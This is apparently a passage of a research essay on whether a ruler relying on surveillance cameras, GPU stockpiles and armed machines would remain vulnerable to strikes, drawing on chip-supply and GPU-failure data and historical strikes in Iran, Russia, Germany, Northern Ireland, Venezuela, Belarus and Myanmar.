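Stockpiles can reduce the impact of losing a supplier. Hurricane Helene stopped mining at Spruce Pine in September 2024, but the mines restarted within weeks and chip production elsewhere continued.

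### What people do in an automated factory

TSMC has automated much of the routine work. Vehicles carry wafers between machines, and software assigns batches to machines and checks for defects and failing equipment. The company still employed 24,917 technicians at the end of 2025, enough to fill about 5,100 posts around the clock. It also had 44,690 "professionals", a category that includes its engineers. Its total workforce had grown by 8 percent in a year.

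Technicians clean the machines, replace worn parts and get them running again after a fault. Engineers adjust temperatures, gas flows and timings, and work out why the yield (the share of chips that work) has fallen. Small errors matter because making a chip takes so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps spoils one chip in 10,000, about 90 percent of the chips work, but if each spoils one in 1,000, only about 37 percent do.

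The companies that build the machines also keep engineers near their customers. ASML has offices in the Taiwanese chip cities of Hsinchu and Tainan, in Hwasung in South Korea, and in Chandler, Arizona. ASML reports that its support engineers use AI to diagnose machines, which may reduce the number of people needed for each repair. For now, the company plans to keep expanding manufacturing and customer support while cutting about 1,700 jobs, including some leadership roles, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026).

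In October 2022 the United States restricted how American companies and citizens could support advanced chip factories in China, and toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. YMTC kept producing chips, and Chinese toolmakers took over some of the work. A factory can keep running without foreign engineers, at least when it has skilled staff of its own and a domestic industry to support it.

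AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shares Lee's view that chip-making depends on tacit knowledge, and adds that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship. TSMC's training fits this description, with a rule that 70 percent of learning comes from experience, 20 percent from feedback and guidance, and 10 percent from courses. But TSMC also tries to record what its engineers know. It registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, about seven for every current employee, and it is building software that turns engineers' experience into standard procedures. The more of this knowledge TSMC records, the more a ruler could learn by seizing or stealing its records.

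### TSMC's move to Arizona

TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and planned to start production there in 2024. In July 2023 it delayed this to 2025. It blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, and said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's building unions disputed this and accused the company of using the delay as an excuse to bring in foreign labour.

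The company had already sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training that often lasted a year or more. By 2024 about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. The factory began volume production around the end of that year, and early yields were reportedly slightly better than those of comparable factories in Taiwan.

In his conversation with Cotra, Lee wondered whether the difficulty of moving tacit knowledge to America was the main obstacle to building more chip factories there. TSMC's experience in Arizona only partly supports this, because the knowledge did move once TSMC moved the people who had it, and much of the delay came before any chips were made. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, began production less than three years after construction started, though it makes older kinds of chips. Building rules and relations with unions may explain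 some of the difference.

A ruler who had to copy such a factory without its owner's consent would find it harder. China has come closest. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, hired Liang Mong-song, a former head of research at TSMC, in 2017. By 2022, without ASML's most advanced machines, SMIC was making chips of a kind TSMC had first mass-produced in 2018. SMIC was already an established chipmaker with government backing, and it could still buy many foreign tools, so a smaller country could not expect to do as well.

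### The older chips in cameras and drones

Cameras and drones mostly use much simpler chips. A small drone has a microcontroller to keep it steady and power transistors to drive its motors. A camera has an image sensor and a video processor. Factories can make most of these with methods already in use ten to twenty years ago.

At least a dozen countries have such factories, among them China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States, Germany, France, Italy, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia. Few could keep their factories running for long without imported machines, wafers and chemicals. Still, if one country refuses a buyer, the buyer can usually go to another.

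TSMC and three European companies are building a chip factory in Dresden, where they plan to employ about 2,000 people and process 40,000 wafers a month, which works out to about 7.5 hours of work per wafer. If a camera needs five chips averaging 25 square millimetres each, and a wafer holds about 2,700 such chips, a million cameras would need about 1,850 wafers. The Dresden factory could process that many in a day and a half, with about as much labour as eight full-time employees provide in a year. In practice, the chips would come from several factories, because image sensors and memory need their own production lines.

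A government with one factory of this size could supply its police with cameras indefinitely, if it could keep the factory supplied. The 2,000 employees would have little immediate leverage, because the government could store a year's supply of chips in very little space.

### How Russia got chips under sanctions

Russia is a test case for how far sellers can deny a country these chips. Its own factories make only fairly old types in modest quantities, and TSMC stopped supplying Russian chip designers after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and its allies banned exports of a long list of electronics at the same time.

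That August, RUSI researchers reported finding at least 450 foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons and military systems, most of them from American companies. Some had arrived before the war, but Russia kept buying chips through traders in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the most important battlefield components in the first ten months of 2023 were only about a tenth below their pre-invasion level.

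The sanctions made the goods more expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled products rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers. Russia could afford this because chips are a small part of a weapon's cost. Electronic components made up about 11 percent of the leaked Geran budget, so doubling their price would raise the drone's cost by about 11 percent.

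It is also hard to keep chips from drone makers because they need such a small share of the world's supply. If each of the 60,000 long-range drones that Russia planned for 2026 used 100 chips (an invented number), the total would be 6 million, while the world's factories sell roughly a trillion chips a year.

Advanced AI chips are easier to control because each one costs thousands of dollars and only a few companies sell them in quantity. Some still get past the controls, and American prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

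### How long AI chips last

AI Impacts put the life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Other estimates vary widely, and the people who make them often have money at stake:

- An unnamed Google architect, quoted in BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, gave one to three years under heavy use.
- The investor Michael Burry, who accuses cloud companies of overstating the life of their chips, thinks two or three years is realistic, according to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*.
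- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Berlin conference that the actual life had risen from about four years to eight or more, iXBT's *Nvidia* (2026) reported.

Much of this argument is about when chips stop being profitable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a company with limited electricity may do better to scrap a working chip and use the power for a newer one. A ruler who only wants to monitor the streets doesn't have to match a competitor's profits, so when chips break matters more to him than when they stop being profitable.

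Many old chips are still running. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes a contract to rent out A100 chips, a model from 2020, into 2029. One reason old chips stay in use is that the buildings that house them can't power or cool the newest machines. Google says its own AI chips are in full use after seven or eight years. The blogger Sean Goedecke repeats a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired an A100 server. These examples show that chips can last, but not how many failed or how many parts the companies replaced.

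### Counting the failures

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes running 128 second-hand GPUs, of a model released in 2018, continuously for a year. The team tested the chips first and threw out the weak ones. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 faults they recorded. The other eight were broken parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. The paper's failure rate of 6.25 percent a year counts all eight parts. The rate for GPUs alone was 0.8 percent, though with only one failure the true figure could be as high as about 4 percent.

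Titan, an American government supercomputer that ran for almost seven years with 18,688 GPUs, provides a much larger sample. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU use. In a cleaned version of the same data, *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 1,127 GPUs whose first failure was a lost connection and 3,093 whose first failure was a serious memory error. These 4,220 failures over roughly 100,000 years of use give a rate of about 4 percent a year. Some of the memory errors happened on healthy chips, so the share that died was probably lower.

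That average hides a sudden rise in failures. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, traces the rise to a manufacturing fault on the circuit board around the chip. For its first two years, Titan had about one GPU failure a week. Failures began to climb in 2015, and after three and a half years of operation the machine was losing 12 nodes (each with one GPU) a day, about 84 times the early rate. Nvidia no longer made the part, so finding or manufacturing 9,500 replacements took until July 2017.

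A ruler who bought all his GPUs at once could see many of them fail together, with no manufacturer to help. If he had based his stockpile on two years of records with few failures, he would have far too few spares. Buying different models from different years would reduce the risk that they all fail together.

Two other figures are harder to interpret. Gulf News attributes an annual failure rate of 9 percent to a Meta study of its Llama AI model. Meta's report on training Llama 3 lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory during 54 days on 16,384 chips, which also works out to 9 percent a year. But a chip that interrupts a training run isn't necessarily dead. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

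*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. The average GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time, and staff could clear many errors by restarting the server. Other faults need outside experts. The acknowledgements of *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, a 2024 paper about two of Meta's clusters, thank Nvidia's teams in Israel for helping to trace failures. A ruler under sanctions would lose that help along with the supply of new chips.

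### What survives of a stockpile

The table applies each rate to a stock of GPUs that nobody repairs or replaces, assuming the rate stays the same every year, as in the run-down formula for drones.

| Basis for the rate | Failures a year | Left after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, GPUs only | 0.8% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Titan, whole life | 4% | 92% | 82% | 66% |
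| Cao and colleagues, all parts | 6.25% | 88% | 72% | 52% |
| Llama 3 interruptions | 9% | 83% | 62% | 39% |
| Average life of six years | 15% | 72% | 43% | 19% |
| Titan's older GPUs after the replacements | 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| IBM's lower figure, 2% a month | 22% | 62% | 30% | 9% |

If AI Impacts meant that GPUs break after five to seven years on average, between 13 and 18 percent would fail each year. Titan's defective boards failed faster than that, and IBM's hardware would have too without repairs. The other counts suggest that GPUs fail more slowly, so five to seven years looks more like the time companies usually keep them than the time they physically last. But almost all the evidence comes from the first seven or eight years of use. Nobody has published a count of how many GPUs still work after ten years, and the failure rate could rise sharply with age, as it did on Titan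 because of the faulty boards.

Technicians greatly affect how much of the stock is usable. Suppose each server has eight GPUs and the software needs all eight. If 4 percent of GPUs fail each year, 82 percent would still work after five years, but only about 19 percent of servers would have a full set. Technicians could recover most of the difference by moving good GPUs out of broken servers. Software that handles each camera separately could use a server with seven working GPUs, so a police system would lose less capacity than one that trained large AI models.

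Spares extend the time further if they don't age on the shelf. If 9 percent of 70,000 GPUs failed each year, a ruler would need 6,300 replacements a year, or 63,000 for ten years. At the second-hand price of $18,500 that Cao and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100, these would cost about $1.2 billion. He could also buy much older models. The GPUs in Cao and colleagues' cluster now sell for about $60 each, but running a large language model on them emitted more than 40 times as much carbon per unit of output as running it on current hardware, mostly from the electricity they used. Relying on them would make him less dependent on foreign chipmakers but more dependent on his own power workers.

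### Whether dependence on foreign chips limits a ruler

A chip cut-off would quickly affect a ruler who wanted to expand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued, a country whose stock didn't grow would fall almost sevenfold behind in two years. This would matter a great deal in an arms race, and also to a ruler who planned to replace his support workforce with robots, since each robot needs chips and the AI systems that direct the robots need more.

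Holding on to power at home takes much less. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a million cameras need about 20 MW of servers. A ruler who had a 100 MW data centre could lose four-fifths of his GPUs before he ran short. At a loss rate of 9 percent a year, that would take about 17 years, and at 20 percent about seven. The cameras and drones would also need new chips as they wore out, but Russia's experience suggests that he could get those at a higher price. A foreign embargo alone probably wouldn't bring down his surveillance system before he found other suppliers.

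Better data could change these estimates. Epoch AI's databases of AI chip sales and of imports by country give a rough idea of how many chips each government could seize or buy at home. A count by model and age would show how many years of use those chips have left. Cloud companies could publish how many GPUs failed permanently at each age, separately from errors that a restart fixed and from failures of boards, fans and power supplies. Titan's operators released such records because a government laboratory ran the machine, but commercial owners have financial reasons to keep theirs private.

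The most useful test would be to run a few thousand ageing GPUs for several years with no new parts and no help from the manufacturer. The operators would record how much computing capacity remained each month and how many hours technicians spent salvaging parts. A separate trial would have to measure how much computing a city's cameras need, because the assumed 20 watts per camera could be several times too high or too low.

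## Strikes by oil, rail and power workers against governments

A government can store years' worth of spare chips, but it usually holds much smaller stocks of fuel and almost no electricity. Oil, rail and power workers have exploited this in strikes that helped to bring down Iran's monarchy in 1979 and defeated governments in Russia, Germany and Northern Ireland. Similar strikes in Venezuela, Belarus and Myanmar failed.

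### Iran's oil strikes, 1978–79

Iran produced about 6 million barrels of oil a day in 1978 and exported about 5 million of them. *The Iranian Oil Crisis* (Phillips, 1979), a paper for an American think tank, puts the industry's workforce at 67,000. Contractors employed many more.

The strikes began at the Tehran refinery in early September, after eight months of demonstrations against the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. Officials made concessions, and the workers were back by early October. On 16 October workers at the Abadan refinery in the south began a sit-in, and this strike spread much further. According to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*, 37,000 strikers cut output to about 1.5 million barrels a day, which cost the government about $60 million a day. On average, each striker was withholding about 120 barrels a day, worth roughly $1,600.

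The shah's army broke this strike. Jafari (2018), in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*, reconstructed the events from secret police files and interviews with 20 oil workers. On 12 November troops with batons and bayonets entered the Abadan refinery. Over the following days they arrested workers at home and forced others back to work, while the provincial governor offered a 22 percent pay rise. About 80 percent of the southern oil workers had returned by 19 November, and output was almost back to normal five days later.

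Soldiers were much less useful as oil workers. The army brought in retired employees and navy technicians, but Jafari reports that the navy men did an estimated $3 million of damage at the Aghajari field. Some did not know which way the oil was supposed to flow through the pipes.

Foreign staff might have done better, but they were leaving. NZPA-Reuter's *Fearful oil men pull out of Iran* describes an American company that chartered three planes in a week to evacuate its employees and their families. Industry sources thought restoring full output would take five to six weeks even if the strike ended. It took about two weeks, so the Iranians who went back to work could evidently manage without many of the foreigners. Long-term work such as drilling depended more on foreigners. Phillips notes that only three of Iran's 60 drilling crews were entirely Iranian.

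Coerced workers also resisted. At Abadan many turned up but worked slowly, and managers rearranged the maintenance shifts to identify them.

### Fuel for the army and for homes

The oil workers went on strike again in early December, better organised and explicitly demanding that the shah leave. Output fell at once by 2 million barrels a day, a third of the normal level, according to sources cited by The Harvard Crimson (1978). Officials threatened to dismiss the strikers, and more than 6,000 workers resigned. The threat could achieve little while the government had nobody to replace them. Exports stopped on 26 December. Brelis's report from the oilfields, *One Man's Word Is Law*, puts the lowest output at 75,000 barrels a day, just over 1 percent of normal.

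The strikers needed money to hold out this long. The government had closed the Tehran refinery union's bank account, so students collected money for the workers, and bazaar merchants gave much more through the clergy. Intimidation also helped sustain the strike. One group attacked a bus carrying people to work. An Islamist oil worker recalled an agreement to kill strikebreakers who were essential to oil production and ignored repeated warnings.

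By January the army and the ministries were short of fuel, according to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Jafari doesn't say how much the army had left, so it is hard to tell when its vehicles would have stopped. Iran as a whole was using about 960,000 barrels a day, almost four times what it was producing. An oil workers' organisation claimed that the government was withholding a year's supply held in the depots. That is hard to believe, because a year's supply would have been about 350 million barrels, or nearly two months of Iran's normal output.

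The shortage also hurt the strikers' supporters, who needed kerosene to cook and heat their homes in winter. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, feared that the shah would use the shortage to justify a crackdown. On 29 December he asked the politician Mehdi Bazargan to lead a committee that would persuade some workers to produce oil for use inside Iran. Strikers in the south agreed, on condition that they could stop again if the government broke the terms. Brelis reported that Khomeini was allowing 900,000 barrels a day for domestic needs and nothing for export.

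Supplying homes without supplying the army depended on controlling distribution. *Centrality of class independence* (Jafari, 2021) describes young volunteers, usually directed by a local mosque, who handed out fuel coupons and took kerosene from door to door. In Hamadan, the head of the state oil company's office refused to supply the secret police. Power workers were also selective, and in December they blacked out parts of Tehran during the government-controlled evening television news.

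The oil workers lost control of their own strike. By late January Khomeini's committee was running most of the oil industry and even issuing export permits. After the revolution, strike committees continued to manage oilfields and refineries without some 800 foreign technicians, but the new government repressed the committees and banned them in early 1982. MERIP (1980), a magazine about the Middle East, reported that some plants were being stripped for parts to keep others running after an American boycott.

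### How much the oil strike contributed

Oil workers were only part of the revolt. Millions of people demonstrated that winter, and a walkout by 11,000 employees had already grounded the national airline. The army was also losing discipline. *Iranian Army discipline cracks during protest*, a newspaper report from December, cites opposition and diplomatic sources who said a shooting in a barracks mess hall had killed at least nine officers. One officer whose job was to arrest strikers belonged to a left-wing guerrilla group and gave the group the strikers' names so it could warn them. The shah left Iran on 16 January, and the generals declared the army neutral on 11 February, after two days of street fighting.

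Jafari calls the Iranian oil strikes the only ones he knows of that heavily determined the outcome of a revolution. He thinks they damaged the government's finances and its ability to repress, and raised the opposition's morale. The loss of revenue was probably the least urgent of the government's problems. Iran had foreign reserves of around $12 billion, enough to replace the $60 million a day in lost revenue for about 200 days, and the monarchy fell after fewer than 60 days without exports. The queues for petrol showed everyone that the shah was no longer in control, which may have mattered more than the lost revenue to a conscript deciding whether to obey.

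### Russia's railways, 1905

In 1905, railway workers brought Russia's trains to a stop in about ten days. The strike began on the line from Moscow to Kazan on 20 October. Most of the country's 750,000 or so railway employees joined it, followed by factory workers, telegraph operators and many professionals. Because of the strike, Tsar Nicholas II's ministers had to travel by steamer to see him at his palace outside St Petersburg.

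The army had railway troops, but far too few to run the network. Much of the rest of the army was in Manchuria, where Russia had just lost a war with Japan, and could come home only by rail. The tsar wanted his cousin, Grand Duke Nicholas, to become military dictator, but the grand duke refused. On 30 October the tsar promised civil liberties and an elected parliament with a say over new laws. The strike ended within days.

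In December the railway workers struck again, alongside an armed uprising in Moscow. They stopped most of the lines into the city, but the government kept the line from St Petersburg running under guard. That one line was enough to bring in a regiment of the imperial guard, which shelled the rebel district into surrender. The fighting killed about a thousand people.

The December defeat suggests that the strike was only part of the reason for the October victory. In October the tsar did not know how many of his soldiers would obey him, and he couldn't move them easily. Two months later he had tested their loyalty and secured a route to move them. Sailors and soldiers had mutinied in several places during the autumn, but enough units stayed loyal to recapture the cities one at a time.

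### The Kapp Putsch, 1920

In March 1920 about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. They installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as chancellor. The army's commanders were unwilling to fire on fellow soldiers, so the government fled and its Social Democratic ministers joined the trade unions in calling a general strike.

About 12 million people joined the strike against Kapp. Berlin lost its trams, gas, electricity and most of its newspapers within about two days. Germany already had a corps of volunteers, the Technische Nothilfe, to run essential plants during strikes, but it could not keep a city of almost four million people supplied. Senior civil servants also ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He resigned on 17 March, four days after taking office.

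The strike could succeed without defeating Kapp's soldiers. They could have kept occupying the government quarter for weeks, but they could not govern while the ministries refused to cooperate. Berlin's security police, who had supported Kapp, then turned against him.

The same army was much more effective against workers in the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region. Tens of thousands of them formed an armed force during the strike and kept fighting after Kapp had gone. Troops crushed them in April with the elected government's approval, killing more than a thousand. Many soldiers who had refused to defend that government against Kapp were willing to fight for it against left-wing workers.

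### Northern Ireland, 1974

Far fewer people were needed to bring down the government of Northern Ireland. In early 1974 Protestant and Catholic politicians began sharing power in an executive drawn from an elected assembly. Many Protestants opposed the executive, above all for its planned links with the Republic of Ireland. On 15 May the Ulster Workers' Council began a strike.

At first many people went to work as usual. Loyalist paramilitaries then put up roadblocks and threatened shopkeepers and factory workers. The council's main strength was at Ballylumford, a power station near Larne where a few hundred workers, most of them Protestants, produced most of the region's electricity. The workers reduced its output in stages, to about 60 percent of normal and later to perhaps a third. Factories closed, and homes had power for only a few hours at a time.

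Britain had more than 15,000 soldiers in Northern Ireland, and they stayed loyal. Army commanders advised that soldiers couldn't run the power stations without the engineers and managers, who might walk out if the army came in. On 27 May soldiers took over 21 petrol stations to supply doctors and other essential users. The Ulster Workers' Council replied that it would withdraw the workers who were still keeping electricity, gas and sewage services going. The next day Brian Faulkner, the leader of Northern Ireland's power-sharing executive, resigned, and the executive collapsed.

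The strikers controlled who could buy petrol or animal feed by issuing passes, much as Iran's committees rationed kerosene. But here the power workers and paramilitaries were bringing down an elected government, and their leverage did not depend on majority support.

In 1977, unionist politicians in Northern Ireland tried to repeat the 1974 strike, with paramilitary support. Most workers at the Ballylumford power station voted against joining, so the electricity supply continued, and the strike failed within two weeks.

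### Venezuela, 2002–03

Venezuela's strike cut oil output almost as far as Iran's had. On 2 December 2002 business leaders, the main union federation and most managers of the state oil company, PDVSA, called a national stoppage to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to perhaps 200,000 within weeks, and drivers queued all night for petrol. Tanker crews joined the strike, and one anchored its ship in the channel used for exports from Lake Maracaibo.

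Chávez dismissed about 18,000 people, nearly half of PDVSA's staff. He could do this because the strikers were mostly managers, engineers and office staff. Many manual workers had stayed, and they reopened wells with retired employees and soldiers. The navy put a new crew on the anchored tanker. Other countries sold Venezuela petrol, so the government did not have to wait for its refineries. The strike had faded by early February.

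The strikers had also controlled much of the software. A joint venture with an American company ran PDVSA's computers, and the government accused the venture's staff of blocking access and sabotaging systems. Workers operated valves and loaded ships by hand until technicians regained control. A fully automated plant might not have had enough people who still knew how to do this work.

Chávez's government survived the strike, but the economy was badly damaged. It was about a quarter smaller in the first three months of 2003 than a year earlier. Officials soon claimed that oil output was back above 3 million barrels a day, but outside estimates were lower, and the state oil company never fully recovered the skills it had lost. The army stayed loyal throughout. Officers had briefly removed Chávez in a coup in April 2002, and after his return he had dismissed those he didn't trust.

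### Belarus and Myanmar

The 2020 strikes in Belarus never stopped anything that the police needed. After Alexander Lukashenko claimed a landslide in that August's presidential election, workers at tractor and truck factories, a refinery and the potash company Belaruskali stopped work or held protest meetings. Belaruskali employed about 16,000 people and earned a good deal of the country's foreign currency, but its production recovered within days. Managers threatened strikers with dismissal, and the police arrested their leaders. Railways and power stations kept running. The opposition called a general strike in late October, but relatively few workers joined it.

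When journalists at Belarusian state television resigned, Russians took over some of their work. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also offered Belarus a loan of $1.5 billion and said he had a police reserve ready to send. He never needed to send it because the Belarusian riot police obeyed orders.

A few railway workers and activists achieved more by sabotage than the strikers had. In early 2022 they burnt signalling cabinets in Belarus to delay Russian trains heading for Ukraine, and drivers had to slow down wherever the signals failed. The police shot some of the saboteurs, and courts sentenced others to more than ten years in prison.

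Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, and within two weeks most of the country's trains had stopped because railway staff had joined a nationwide strike. Thousands of electricity ministry employees also joined, as did doctors, teachers and bank clerks. On 10 March soldiers and police surrounded a railway housing compound in Yangon, arrested strikers and evicted families from their homes. Railway workers elsewhere also lost their homes. The army later got some trains running, slowly and under guard.

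The army could move by road, so losing the railways did not trap it. Most of its money didn't depend on the strikers either. Offshore gas earned roughly half of Myanmar's foreign currency, and small crews kept working on the platforms, most of which were run by foreign companies. Many households refused to pay their electricity bills, which cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars. Soldiers then accompanied the collectors and cut off those who wouldn't pay. Several thousand soldiers and police officers deserted, but no large unit changed sides. The opposition took up arms, and over the following years the army lost much of the countryside but kept the main cities.

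### Iran again, 2021 to 2026

More Iranian oil workers went on strike in 2021 than in the autumn of 1978, with far less effect. The Ecologist's *Oil workers strike in Iran* reports that more than 60,000 took part in the largest strike since the revolution. Most were temporary and contract workers who built and maintained plants, while permanent staff kept the oil and gas flowing. The strikers wanted better pay and contracts, not a new government, and returned to work in early July having gained little.

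The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Oil Industry Workers Go on National Strike in Iran* describes how the authorities kept oil workers from uniting by dismissing activists, tightening hiring to keep out "troublemakers" and setting state-run labour organisations against independent unions. One union said that the Tehran refinery had fired 700 protesters, which the refinery denied.

Iran's gas workers may now have more leverage than its oil workers, because most of the country's electricity comes from gas. *Iranian Oil Workers Launch Historic Strike*, an undated article, describes 15,000 workers striking over pay, conditions and leave at South Pars, the offshore field that supplies most of the country's gas. Their union planned weekly stoppages. In May 2025 lorry drivers went on strike in more than a hundred Iranian cities over fuel quotas and insurance, and the government shelved a plan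 to charge them more for diesel.

Shopkeepers in Tehran's bazaar closed their shops on 28 December 2025 as the currency collapsed, and the uprising spread to every province. Reza Pahlavi, the last shah's son, called from exile for strikes in oil, gas, transport and power. No oil strike on the scale of 1978 followed, and exports seem to have continued. On 8 and 9 January 2026 security forces killed thousands of people while the government shut down the internet. The workers had only days to organise, whereas those of 1978 halted exports after four months of stoppages. Pahlavi also had no network inside the country like the mosques that had fed Khomeini's strikers.

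Two other governments fell in 2025 without a long strike. Nepal's prime minister resigned on 9 September, a day after police shot 19 young protesters. In Madagascar, protests that began over power and water cuts drove out the president in October. He fled when an elite army unit refused to shoot at the protesters and joined their march.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The table sets the cases side by side. The numbers of strikers are rough.

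| Case | Strikers | Length | Could others do the work? | Soldiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1978–79 | at least 37,000 in oil | five months, with breaks | badly | broke one strike, later split | monarchy fell |
| Russia, October 1905 | most of 750,000 on the railways | ten days | barely | many far away, some mutinous | tsar promised a parliament |
| Germany, 1920 | 12 million | under a week | barely | backed the coup or stood aside | coup collapsed |
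| Northern Ireland, 1974 | a few hundred in the main power station | two weeks | not without the engineers | loyal | executive resigned |
| Venezuela, 2002–03 | about 18,000 in oil | nine weeks | yes, after heavy losses | loyal after a purge | president survived |
| Belarus, 2020 | scattered factory workers | days at most sites | mostly not needed | loyal | president survived |
| Myanmar, from 2021 | most railway staff, many power workers | months or longer | partly | mostly loyal | army kept power |

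Strikers' skills and positions mattered more than their numbers. Ballylumford's few hundred workers achieved more than the 60,000 Iranians who went on strike in 2021 because they controlled output directly. But skilled workers still need to act together. PDVSA's managers had skills that were hard to replace, yet enough of their colleagues stayed to keep the company running.

How quickly a strike hurt a government also depended on stocks. A power strike can cut off electricity at once, a city's petrol runs out in days or weeks, and a potash strike hardly affects a government for months. A ruler can add greatly to these stocks by importing what the strikers withhold, as Chávez did with petrol. Distance, winter weather and the workers' control of the depots made Iran's shortage worse.

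Strikes that cut off a government's revenue take longer to work. Venezuela lost most of its export income for two months, and Myanmar's army has gone for years without the revenue from unpaid electricity bills. Both governments could still pay their soldiers. A ruler with large reserves or a friendly neighbour can wait longer than most strikers can go without wages.

Soldiers wavered in Iran and Russia, and some of Kapp's police abandoned him. In the three failed strikes, the security forces mostly obeyed. Northern Ireland is the exception among the successful strikes, and its government was unusual because British ministers, who didn't want to shoot strikers or let Belfast's sewage overflow, could instead govern the region directly from London. Faulkner's colleagues could also resign without fearing prison or exile.

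These cases are too few to show how often such strikes succeed, and they are a biased sample because historians mostly record the strikes that brought down governments. Hardly anyone writes about a refinery strike that failed after two days.

### If the soldiers had been machines

If the shah had had armed robots and drones that always obeyed him, they could have surrounded the Abadan refinery in November as his troops did, and stayed there. They would not have listened to Khomeini's sermons on cassette, shared the workers' cold homes or passed their names to a guerrilla group. The generals could not have declared the army neutral on 11 February unless they controlled the machines. Jafari thinks the oil strikes paved the way for the insurrection, but the insurrection succeeded partly because soldiers changed sides or stayed in barracks. It would probably have failed that week against machines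 that kept shooting.

Machines built to guard and shoot still couldn't have run the refinery, and would have been worse at it than the navy technicians. Replacing soldiers with them would also remove a source of emergency labour, since governments have used soldiers to drive fuel tankers, work railways and reopen oil wells. A ruler with few soldiers would have to find these workers elsewhere or buy robots that could do the work.

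Guards could force people to come to work, as the shah's guards did, but the workers could slow down again. Even close surveillance might not show whether an operator had let a pump overheat on purpose.

Withholding fuel would do less harm to an automated force than to an army of people. The shah had roughly 400,000 soldiers to feed, heat and move about the country. A 100 MW data centre, enough for several million cameras, would burn about 3,800 barrels of diesel a day if it ran on its own engines. At the lowest point of the strike, Iran still produced 75,000 barrels of crude a day. A refinery might turn a quarter of that into diesel, which would be nearly 19,000 barrels a day, or five times what the data centre needed. An almost complete strike would therefore leave enough fuel for the machines, if the ruler could get it refined and delivered. To cut off the supply, strikers would have to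 control the last few tankers as well as the oilfields.

Power workers could still black out street cameras and phone masts that had no power supply of their own. They could target the blackout, as power workers in Tehran did with the television news, but it would also darken the streets where their supporters lived.

Parts would run out more slowly than fuel, and a strike by oil workers wouldn't stop repairs unless mechanics joined it. Without repairs, the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 machines would take at least seven weeks to shrink by half. The last stage of Iran's strike, from early December to the fall of the monarchy, lasted ten weeks. Mechanics with as much support as Iran's strikers could stay out long enough for half the machines to break down, but the other half might be enough to guard the capital.

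Strikers would also need to hold out much longer than they have in the past. Kapp gave up after four days and the tsar after ten, long before any army ran out of supplies. They gave up because too many people had stopped obeying, and their own soldiers or police might be next. A ruler who trusted his machines would not have that reason to give in quickly.

People would still have to choose the machines' targets, update their software and control access to the systems that run them, and any of those people could waver. There would be far fewer of them than soldiers in a barracks, but if the shah had relied on a drone network, a single engineer who locked him out of it could have done what a mutinous regiment did. The opposition would have had to find and persuade that engineer, without a mass of conscripts who could see the crowds for themselves.

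Northern Ireland's executive would probably have fallen even if every soldier there had been a machine, because nobody else could run the Ballylumford power station and the ministers would not let the region go dark. Kapp would still have had no money and no civil service. Automated soldiers would have made the most difference in the Russian strike. If the tsar had kept enough armed machines in each city, he wouldn't have needed trains to bring in troops, and the railway workers would have cut off the cities' food before anything he needed to hold the cities.

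## What the statistics say about strikes and strikebreakers

Political scientists have tried to avoid the historians' bias towards successful strikes by listing every large campaign against a government over many decades, whether it won or lost, and recording who took part. The best early records of strikes against companies come from the American government, which sent agents in the 1880s to ask employers and workers about them.

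### Unions and workers in campaigns against governments

Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2017), in *Striking it Free?*, recorded whether national trade unions took part in campaigns of civil resistance, meaning sustained and mostly unarmed opposition to a government. Campaigns with a national union were more likely to succeed in the short term and less likely to fail, and democracy was more likely to follow. Large campaigns also succeeded more often, but size had no robust link to failure or to later democracy. (Size can affect success without affecting failure because some campaigns end with partial gains.)

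The paper gives two reasons why unions should help. The state partly depends on the people in a union's networks, which gives the campaign leverage. A union also has strong local branches under a loose national structure, so the police can't easily end a campaign by arresting a few leaders. Similarly, Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite (2022) found that African resistance movements between 1990 and 2015 were more likely to be followed by democracy when they included long-lasting organisations that grew out of everyday life and did not compete for office, a description that fits most unions.

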